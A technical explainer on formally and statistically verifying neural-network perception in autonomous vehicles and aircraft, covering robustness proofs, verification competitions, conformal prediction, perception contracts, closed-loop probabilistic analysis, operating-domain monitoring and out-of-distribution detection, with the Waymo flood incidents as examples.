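The program Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons, then repairs those neurons one at a time. It splits the problem into cases where a neuron is "on" or "off" only after repairing that neuron five times. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons before the bounds settled the rest. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

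The team checked ten properties. One was that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it was applied to. Another property concerned a distant, much slower aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, which took over four and a half days of computing in total, and timed out on four others. Reluplex also found an input on which a network's output contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

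One failure was a problem with the requirement. The team had specified that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and 35 networks broke this rule. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

Reluplex could also prove local robustness, but proof time rose steeply with the radius δ. At one test point, a proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

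### What current tools can handle

Verification has become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools that the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. Three solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of under two minutes each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bounds and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

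The winner's results on five sets of problems show how much depends on the network and the property:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
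| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems are easier because they allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because they use operations that are more difficult to bound than ReLUs. No tool proved robustness for any of the traffic-sign problems. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties on a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, which takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. These networks are still far from what a car uses. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks are too large for formal verification.

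The success rates also don't measure what share of ordinary images a tool could handle, because the people who set the problems often removed the easy ones. Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove it robust. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier of small photographs, trained to be robust, that labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for changes of up to two shades. A similar network trained to withstand eight shades was much less accurate on ordinary images, labelling 57.2 per cent correctly, and its certified accuracy for changes of that size was 35.5 per cent.

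Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But that benchmark leaves out most of the images with known counterexamples, so a false claim of robustness would probably go unnoticed. On other problems ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers, and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

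### Why robustness is only a stand-in

A pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian whenever one is there. To prove that it does, engineers would need a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be little reason to train a network. *Generate and Verify* (2020) argues that most of the properties people want from a perception system cannot be formally specified in this way. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about lane markings.

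Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on a person's judgement about a single image. Someone labels a photograph "pedestrian", and the tool proves that the network gives the same answer for all images with very similar pixel values. However, images that look alike to a person can differ by much more than these proofs allow. Suppose a light haze shifts every pixel 5 per cent of the way towards a pale grey with the value 204. A black pixel then rises by about ten shades, which is beyond the radius in most of these proofs, though a driver would hardly notice the haze. Someone who puts on a dinosaur costume changes the image far more but is still a pedestrian. Even another photograph of the same person taken a second later will almost certainly fall outside the proved region.

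A network can also be locally robust and still wrong. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is locally robust at every image for any δ, because its answer never changes. Checking its answers against the correct labels exposes this fault on the test images, but not on the images a car will capture later.

Too large a radius causes a different problem, because the permitted changes may alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network for reading handwritten digits that had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits, so a correct proof that the network's answer would stay the same guaranteed a wrong answer.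 The network agreed with human readers on only 60 per cent of the images altered by an algorithm and 12 per cent of those altered by hand.

A radius of 0.4 is about 100 shades, so this failure is much less of a worry for the small radii used with colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing this measure of distance with one that always matches human judgement is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, we could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

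### More meaningful specifications

Some researchers have responded by asking the tools to prove robustness to physically meaningful changes, such as a movement of the camera, instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In the MetaRoom problems at VNN-COMP 2026, a network had to recognise objects in a room while the camera moved or turned slightly. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and refuting six. This requirement is more natural, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a moving car shifts far more than that between two frames.

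Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write specifications in terms of concepts that people understand. One example is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

which requires that whenever the network answers "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in its representation of the image than "ears". To measure this, the researchers use CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which represents images and text as lists of numbers that can be compared. They fit a linear map from the network's internal representation to CLIP's and check the specification there. An engineer can read such a requirement and judge whether it makes sense. But the result depends on the map and on whether CLIP's idea of "wheels" matches ours, which the researchers can test only statistically. The formula could also hold for a picture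 of a bus that the network has mistaken for a truck.

Engineers can write the most complete specifications when a network has only a few meaningful inputs. The ACAS Xu properties were easy to state because "directly ahead" is a range of angles and distances. For cameras, researchers can get a similarly small set of inputs with a generative model, a second network that produces images from a few numbers. One set of VNN-COMP problems uses a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A perception network then estimates the distance from the generated image. Since the true distance is now an input, engineers can require the estimate to be within a given margin of it. Of 21 such problems, the winning tool proved the requirement for eight and found counterexamples for 12.

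This comes much closer to A → B(A), because it compares the network's answer with the truth, but it moves the difficulty into the generator. Mitra and colleagues describe similar work on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, and point out that the guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to draw fog, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover foggy conditions. Because of this limit, the work included a measurement of how well the generator covered plausible images.

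### Statistical guarantees

Two other methods accept some uncertainty in return for working with networks of any size. Both treat the network as a black box.

Randomised smoothing makes a new classifier g out of the network f. It adds random noise ε to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c)

The noise in each value is independent and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that g then gives the same answer for every x′ with

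‖x − x′‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance ‖x − x′‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. For example, if σ is 0.5 and 1,000 fresh noisy copies all receive the expected label, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. A change of that size can turn one colour value from black to full brightness, but spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, it amounts to less than one shade per value.

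The guarantee applies to g, not f, so the car would have to run the network many times on every frame. The network must also remain accurate on noisy images, or p will be too low to be useful. The method still measures distance in pixels, so it has the same problems with fog and costumes.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the true label. Instead of a single answer, the system reports a set of labels that is likely to contain the right one. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

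1. Developers collect n labelled images that the network has not seen in training. For each, they compute the score s = 1 − (the probability that the network gives to the true label). A high score means that the network did badly.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and an error rate of 10 per cent, it is the 900th lowest score.
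3. For a new image X, the system reports the set C(X) of all labels whose score would be at most q.

If Y is the true label, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds however large or badly trained the network is, although a bad network will produce sets with so many labels that they are useless.

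This guarantee holds only on average. Suppose nine in ten images come from daytime and one in ten from the night. If the sets contain the true label 95 per cent of the time by day and 45 per cent by night, the overall rate is exactly 90 per cent, which meets the guarantee but does little to protect a pedestrian at night. Developers can calibrate separately for day and night if they have enough labelled images of each, but they can do this only for distinctions they have thought of. The error rates that researchers achieve may also be high for a safety argument. Mitra and colleagues mention a simulated race car with noisy laser sensors, for which a method based on conformal prediction guaranteed safety with a probability of 75 per cent.

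Exchangeability is hard to maintain on the road. Successive video frames resemble each other, so a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next. The car's movements also affect which images it receives. When it enters a town with unfamiliar signs or a new kind of vehicle appears, the old scores may no longer predict the new ones. Developers can recalibrate with recent images, but only after someone has noticed the change and labelled the images.

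## How perception errors become accidents

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss a pedestrian in 1 per cent of camera frames, and a car has ten frames in which to notice someone stepping into the road. Detector A's misses are independent, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. It misses the person in all ten frames with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Detector B always recognises 99 people out of 100 and never recognises the other one, perhaps because of an unusual coat. It misses the person in all ten frames with probability 0.01. The detectors have the same miss rate per frame, but B is 10¹⁸ times as likely to miss someone in all ten.

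Real detectors fall between A and B. If r is the chance that one miss is followed by another, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × r⁹. This is about 2 in 100,000 for r = 0.5 and about 4 in 1,000 for r = 0.9. r is probably high, because consecutive frames resemble each other. Accuracy doesn't measure r, because it depends only on the number of misses and not on whether they were consecutive.

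Extra sensors help less than one might expect for the same reason. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in 0.01 per cent of cases. Now suppose that all the misses happen in heavy rain, which makes up 5 per cent of driving. Each sensor then misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in the rain. Even if the sensors fail independently of each other during the rain, both miss with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent, which is 20 times higher. In general, if two sensors each have a miss rate of p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss with probability

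p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.1 makes a joint miss about 11 times as likely as it would be under independence.

### Perception contracts

Whether a perception error causes an accident depends on the closed loop, in which sensing affects action and action changes what the system senses next. One way to verify this loop is to use a perception contract, which is a bound on the perception error. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the error stays within the bound, then measure how often the network's error does so.

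For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose the contract requires the estimated distance to a pedestrian to be within 2 metres of the true distance, and the car brakes when the estimate falls to 14 metres. The true distance is then at least 12 metres, so the car stops with at least 2 metres to spare, ignoring any delay between frames. If the network could be wrong by 5 metres, the true distance might be only 9 metres, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

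More formally, let h(x, e) be the network's output when the true state is x and the environment, such as the light and weather, is e. A contract M gives each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. It has to meet two conditions over a stated range of states and environments:

- Conformance: h(x, e) always lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if every output it receives lies in M(x).

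Together, correctness and conformance imply that the real system is safe. Engineers can prove correctness with established methods for control systems, without looking inside the network. Mitra and colleagues point out that network verifiers cannot prove conformance, because it concerns the true state of the world. Engineers therefore have to test it on labelled data.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied this method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and angle. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on its way down. The team proceeded as follows:

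1. They sampled aircraft states, brightness levels and sun angles, and ran the actual perception code on the resulting images.
2. They fitted a contract that gives each true state a range of outputs wide enough to contain at least 91 per cent of the samples.
3. They computed every state the aircraft could reach if perception obeyed the contract.
4. If some of those states lay outside the boxes, they divided the starting positions into smaller sets, removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fitted a new contract.

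After 12 rounds, all the reachable states lay inside the boxes. The contract contained 92.4 per cent of about 40,000 sampled outputs. The procedure also revealed that, at nearly normal brightness, glare from the sun at certain angles prevented the network from finding the runway points. A single accuracy figure would hide this hazard. The aircraft left the boxes in eight of ten simulated landings under the lighting conditions that the team had removed.

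The proof's weakness is that it requires every output to satisfy the contract. When the researchers ran 30 more landings under the approved conditions, 98.6 per cent of roughly 30,000 outputs satisfied it. That is about 14 violations per landing on average, and the proof does not cover a landing with even one. All 30 aircraft still stayed inside the boxes, probably because a brief error does little harm when the next estimate corrects it. Fourteen violations in a row just before touchdown could be much more serious but would give the same conformance rate.

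Engineers can also derive the requirement before they have a network. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts with no restrictions on perception's outputs, then computes the weakest condition on them that keeps the system safe. Developers can use this condition as a target when they train and test the network.

### Control that allows for error

A known error bound can also go into the controller. Let d be the distance to an obstacle, v the car's speed and a its braking rate. The quantity

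b = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would remain if the car braked now, so the car must keep b at or above zero. If the estimate of d can be wrong by up to ε, the controller must keep the estimated b at or above ε instead. Mitra and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, called measurement-robust control barrier functions, in which the bound can vary with the state and engineers can learn it from labelled data. Larger errors make the system more cautious. In the braking example, an error of up to 30 metres would force the car to brake for anything that appeared to be within 40 metres.

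Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract to correct a network's estimates during driving. Since the true state is unknown at that point, they run the contract backwards. Given an output y, they find the set of all true states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in this set were the true one. For instance, if the network estimates 20 metres to the car ahead and the contract allows an error of 5 metres, the controller assumes 15.

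This correction provably keeps the system safe under three assumptions. The network must obey the contract, the controller must be safe when perception is perfect, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last assumption is reasonable for following distance, because braking hard enough for a 15-metre gap is also hard enough for a 25-metre gap. It is less convincing for lane position, because steering right helps a car at the left edge of its lane but could push a car already right of centre out of the lane.

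They tested the correction in CARLA, a driving simulator, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two standard networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the remaining 12, according to the logs, the true state had fallen outside the computed set, which breaks the first assumption. The team had learned the set from 5,000 examples, and on test data it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The researchers deliberately chose extreme weather, so the 45 failures do not indicate how often such networks fail on real roads.

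All of these techniques work best for quantities such as distance and heading, where an error has a size. A missed pedestrian is harder to handle. If the contract allows the output "nobody there" when someone is 20 metres ahead, a cautious controller has to treat every apparently empty road as if someone might be there. Forbidding that output avoids this problem, but then the proof no longer applies when the network misses someone.

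### From a confusion matrix to a probability

Probabilistic abstraction estimates how likely each error is and calculates how often the whole system will fail, whereas contracts divide outputs into permitted and forbidden ones. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues demonstrated this method in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle at which it is pointing. The team calculated the probability of two failures: moving more than 8 metres from the line and turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

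They began by dividing position into five categories and heading into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and made a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. For heading, they are:

| True heading | Images | Network answers "left" | Network answers "straight" | Network answers "right" |
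|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a model of the aircraft. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random, looks up the controller's response and moves the aircraft. This model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead to failure.

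The first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published model. An aircraft that is on the line and heading straight has about a 27 per cent chance of turning right by mistake, mostly because the network classifies its heading as left. Once it is right of the line and heading right, the chance that another perception error turns it further right, past 35 degrees, is about 4 per cent. The chance of this failure within two steps is therefore about 1 per cent.

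The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and its running time does not depend on the size of the network. But the result is only as accurate as the matrix. TaxiNet never classified left as right in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but they left out errors that had not appeared in the data, and calculating the intervals took too long for more than four steps.

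The study also assumes that the images are independent samples from a distribution that does not change over time. Its model draws a new error at every step, as if the aircraft were using detector A. The same problem affects the study's runtime check, which rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong and has the system take another picture. About 18 per cent of images fail the check, so in the model the probability of three failures in a row is about 0.6 per cent. However, a dirty lens could cause all three pictures to fail.

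Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how much one shared cause matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a confusion matrix for each group. The network estimated heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line within 40 steps, provided it has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and heading straight:

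| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 |

The pooled figure comes from a single matrix for all the images, which is equivalent to assuming that the lighting is chosen at random again at every step. The figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for the dark. An airport that relied on it might ban the system in conditions where it works fairly well, or allow it in conditions where it fails more than half the time.

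The researchers also proved a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. If every stretch of the journey has a failure probability of at most ε, and each leaves the aircraft in a state from which this bound still holds, then k stretches have a failure probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Within "bright" and "dark", however, the model draws a new error at each step, so it would not capture, for example, a worn section of centre line that causes the network to make errors for several seconds.

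### Replacing the camera with a model

Another approach keeps the network and replaces the camera with a mathematical model that turns a physical state into an image. For simple scenes, this model can be geometric. Mitra and colleagues describe work that represents the surroundings as triangles and calculates the image a pinhole camera would produce from each position. The calculation took about an hour even for artificial road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges.

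For more complicated scenes, researchers use generative models like the one described earlier. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a taxiing aircraft with a smaller perception network, which receives images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Their method had four steps:

1. They trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images.
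2. They joined the generator to the perception network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, which makes it small enough for existing verifiers.
3. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause in each cell.
4. From these angles, they worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

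This method, reachability analysis, showed that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, will be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. The result does not require errors to be independent, because the analysis considers every possible image at every step, including sequences that repeat the same error. In this respect it is stronger than a probability calculated from a confusion matrix. But the generator again limits the guarantee, and its training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway.

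The results are also pessimistic, for the same reason that interval bounds are too loose within a network. If the aircraft is either on the left pointing right or on the right pointing left, separate ranges for position and heading also include the case where it is on the right pointing right. These false possibilities multiply with each step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the problem by analysing several steps together as one large network.

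*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, with the starting distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. For greyscale images, the previous best verifier left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The new method decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. For colour images, it has decided over 80 per cent so far. The greyscale analysis took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the scene had a single obstacle.

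The more accurate perception network was harder to verify in this study. The verifier proved only 10 cells safe in about ten hours with a larger network that had an average distance error of 0.17 metres, compared with 120 cells for a simpler network with an error of 0.38 metres.

Researchers disagree about how a camera model should represent variation. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a model that produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that the random inputs of earlier generators have no physical meaning, so engineers must choose wide ranges for them and the verifier spends computation on images that no camera would take. They also train their model to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller, which they identify by covering small patches and measuring how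 much the controller's action changes. The calculated ranges of safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an earlier type of generator.

Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state cannot represent changes in lighting. Their own model has inputs that stand for physical quantities, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. This seems better for a safety argument, since a narrow result is of little use if it omits the conditions that cause errors. However, they trained the model on simulated images and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

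### Weighting errors by their consequences

Most developers still compare detectors using scores that do not require a model of the vehicle. Researchers have tried to improve these scores by giving more weight to errors that matter for driving. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors about objects and lanes in one score between 0 and 1, but acknowledges that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

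Other measures use the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the best-known one, the planning KL-divergence. It gives the planner the true objects and then the detected objects, and measures how much the probabilities of the possible paths change. Suppose the planner brakes with probability 0.9 when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and this probability falls to 0.1, the divergence is

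0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

If the detector misses a parked car behind and the probability falls only to 0.89, the divergence is about 0.0005.

The measure assumes that a larger change of plan means a worse outcome, a weakness that *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) identifies. A perception error might cause a car to pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, which is a large change but may be equally safe. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an alternative that does not depend on a particular planner. It uses a formal definition of a dangerous situation, such as following another car too closely, to decide which errors are relevant to safety.

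There is only weak evidence that such measures predict safety better than accuracy does. In the 2020 work on the planning KL-divergence, people without special training agreed with it significantly more often than with standard scores. This shows that it matches human judgement about which errors are serious, but not that it predicts crashes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested prediction more directly by connecting detectors to a planner and letting it drive. A different planner-based measure, the average change in the planned path, had correlations of 0.78 with overall driving performance and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Standard detection scores correlated more strongly with both. The result might differ with another planner or a better measure of driving performance, but it gives developers no reason to abandon the standard scores.

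Weighting also fails to distinguish the two detectors at the start of this section if developers average the scores of individual frames. Missing ten pedestrians for one frame each then counts the same as missing one pedestrian for ten frames. To tell the detectors apart, developers would have to record how long each miss lasts and compare it with the time the car has left to react.

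## Situational awareness and the limits of the operating domain

A car can detect a hazard correctly and still drive into it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA. The water swept the car into a creek, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt. A perception test would probably have counted the detection as a success.

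Acting sensibly on a detection takes situational awareness, which means understanding what is happening nearby and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided it into three levels in 1995:

- **Perception** means noticing the relevant things nearby. In a machine, the detectors do this, and their output might be "water on the road, 40 metres ahead".
- **Comprehension** means working out what those things add up to, given the current goal. The machine has to combine its detections with maps, rules and stored knowledge to conclude, for example, that the water is too deep to cross.
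- **Projection** means predicting what will happen next, for example that the car will lose its grip if it continues.

Each level of situational awareness is harder to check than the one before. Engineers can compare detections with labelled images. To check comprehension, they need to know the water's depth, which a picture of its surface rarely shows. They can compare projections with what happened later, but if the car stops at the water's edge, they don't find out whether it would have got across.

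The recall report does not identify which level failed in San Antonio. Since the car slowed, its software must have treated the water as some kind of hazard. It may have misjudged the depth or wrongly predicted that the car would get through. It may also have assessed the situation correctly but given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, which would be a fault in the decision.

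### The operational design domain

Developers can keep an autonomous system out of some difficult situations by restricting it to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions they designed it to work in. The automotive definition that Leahy and colleagues cite covers the surroundings, the geographical area, the time of day, and the kinds of traffic and road that must be present or absent. Guarantees about a driverless car usually assume that it stays inside this domain.

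To check that assumption during a trip, engineers have to turn the written domain into a formula. Suppose a company's description reads "streets and freeways in the mapped area, except in heavy rain or where the road is flooded or closed". The formula might be

in_area ∧ (speed_limit ≤ 65) ∧ (rain ≤ 10) ∧ ¬flooded ∧ ¬closed

with speed in miles per hour and rain in millimetres per hour. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system, fills in the current values several times a second and reports a violation whenever the formula is false. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring in this way, as a check of whether the surroundings that the car's sensors measure satisfy the written specification. The logic is simple. Getting the values is harder, and the paper notes that methods for measuring them remain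 largely unstandardised.

| Condition | Where the value comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Clock | Very little |
| Inside the mapped area | Satellite positioning and map | Weak signal between tall buildings |
| Speed limit | Map and road signs | Temporary limits |
| Rain | Rain sensor and weather service | Rain varies from one street to the next |
| Flooded road | Cameras, laser scanners, weather alerts | The surface does not show the depth |
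| Closed lane | Cones, signs, notices from road agencies | Layouts vary, cones fall over, notices arrive late |

For the conditions at the bottom of the table, a monitor shows only that the system classifies itself as inside its operating domain, and that classification may be wrong.

The car also has to detect these conditions early enough to stop. Braking from 40 mph at 5 metres per second squared takes 32 metres, or 53 metres if a wet road reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared. A flood monitor is therefore useful only if it can recognise deep water from at least that distance. Limits on the time of day don't have this problem, because a clock is enough to predict when they will be reached.

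Correctly establishing that a vehicle is within its operating domain may not show that its neural networks will work there. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that limits written for the whole vehicle do not always match the limits of the data behind its learned components. For example, the domain might include night driving throughout a city, while all the night-time training images come from streets with lamps. On an unlit street, the vehicle is still within its domain, but nobody has evidence that the pedestrian detector works there. This mismatch is hard to remove because engineers often choose machine learning when they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

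### Monitoring assumptions

Monitors can also check other assumptions. The perception contract in the braking example required the estimated distance to a pedestrian to be within 2 metres of the true distance. The true distance is unknown while the car is driving, but a monitor can detect some violations by comparing two sensors. If the camera's estimate is 20 metres and the laser scanner's is 28, at least one violates the contract, because two estimates within 2 metres of the truth can differ by at most 4. Even if the estimates agree, both may be wrong in the same direction.

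When no sensor can measure a condition, developers can monitor a substitute. Waymo did this on the day of the San Antonio flood. According to the recall report, which covers 3,791 vehicles, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' approved scope of operation, excluding more conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. A computer can check the weather forecast and the map much more easily than the depth of a puddle. But developers must then assume that faster roads are not flooded when the forecast and the map permit driving.

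That assumption failed a month later. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour, according to AJC (2026), the city's newspaper. Quartz (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stood there for roughly an hour before the company recovered it. Waymo's combined inputs had not kept the car away. The company said that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood alert. But it also told AJC that these alerts were only one of its inputs, so an earlier alert might not have kept the car away either.

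The company said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that the flooding temporarily held up "a handful" of others. It suspended the service there for a week. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. A burst main can flood a road on a dry day, when a weather-based monitor would detect nothing unusual. In a May letter, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development.

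### Inputs unlike the training data

Nobody can write a condition for every possible surprise, so out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag any input that is unlike the network's training data. A simple version flags an image when the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label, is below a threshold. Other versions measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images.

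Researchers often measure how well a method detects unusual images by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unusual image a higher "unusualness" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. In OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, one of the stronger methods scored about 96 per cent when the unusual images looked quite different from the training categories, but only about 78 per cent when they looked similar. The harder test is closer to what a car faces, because a flooded road looks much like a wet one.

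Frequent false alarms make such detectors difficult to use. If developers set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images, a detector that checks ten images a second raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay the response to an image that really is unusual.

There are also limits that no better method can remove. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends work from 2022 and proves several impossibility theorems, which describe settings in which no algorithm can learn to detect unusual inputs. Learning here means, roughly, getting as close as we like to the best possible detector, given enough training data, whatever kinds of unusual input turn up.

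A small example illustrates one reason. Suppose a detector receives only the brightness of each image. In the training data, 5 per cent of images have a brightness between 60 and 70, and the rest are brighter, up to 100. Consider two cities:

- In City A, every unusual image has a brightness between 60 and 70. The best detector flags this band. It catches all the unusual images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones.
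- In City B, every unusual image has a brightness above 120. The best detector flags only those images and accepts the band, so it makes no errors.

The training data contain only ordinary images, so they are the same for both cities, and the algorithm produces the same detector. If this detector flags the band, it raises needless alarms in City B, and if it accepts the band, it misses every unusual image in City A. More training data would not help, because the extra images would also be the same for both cities.

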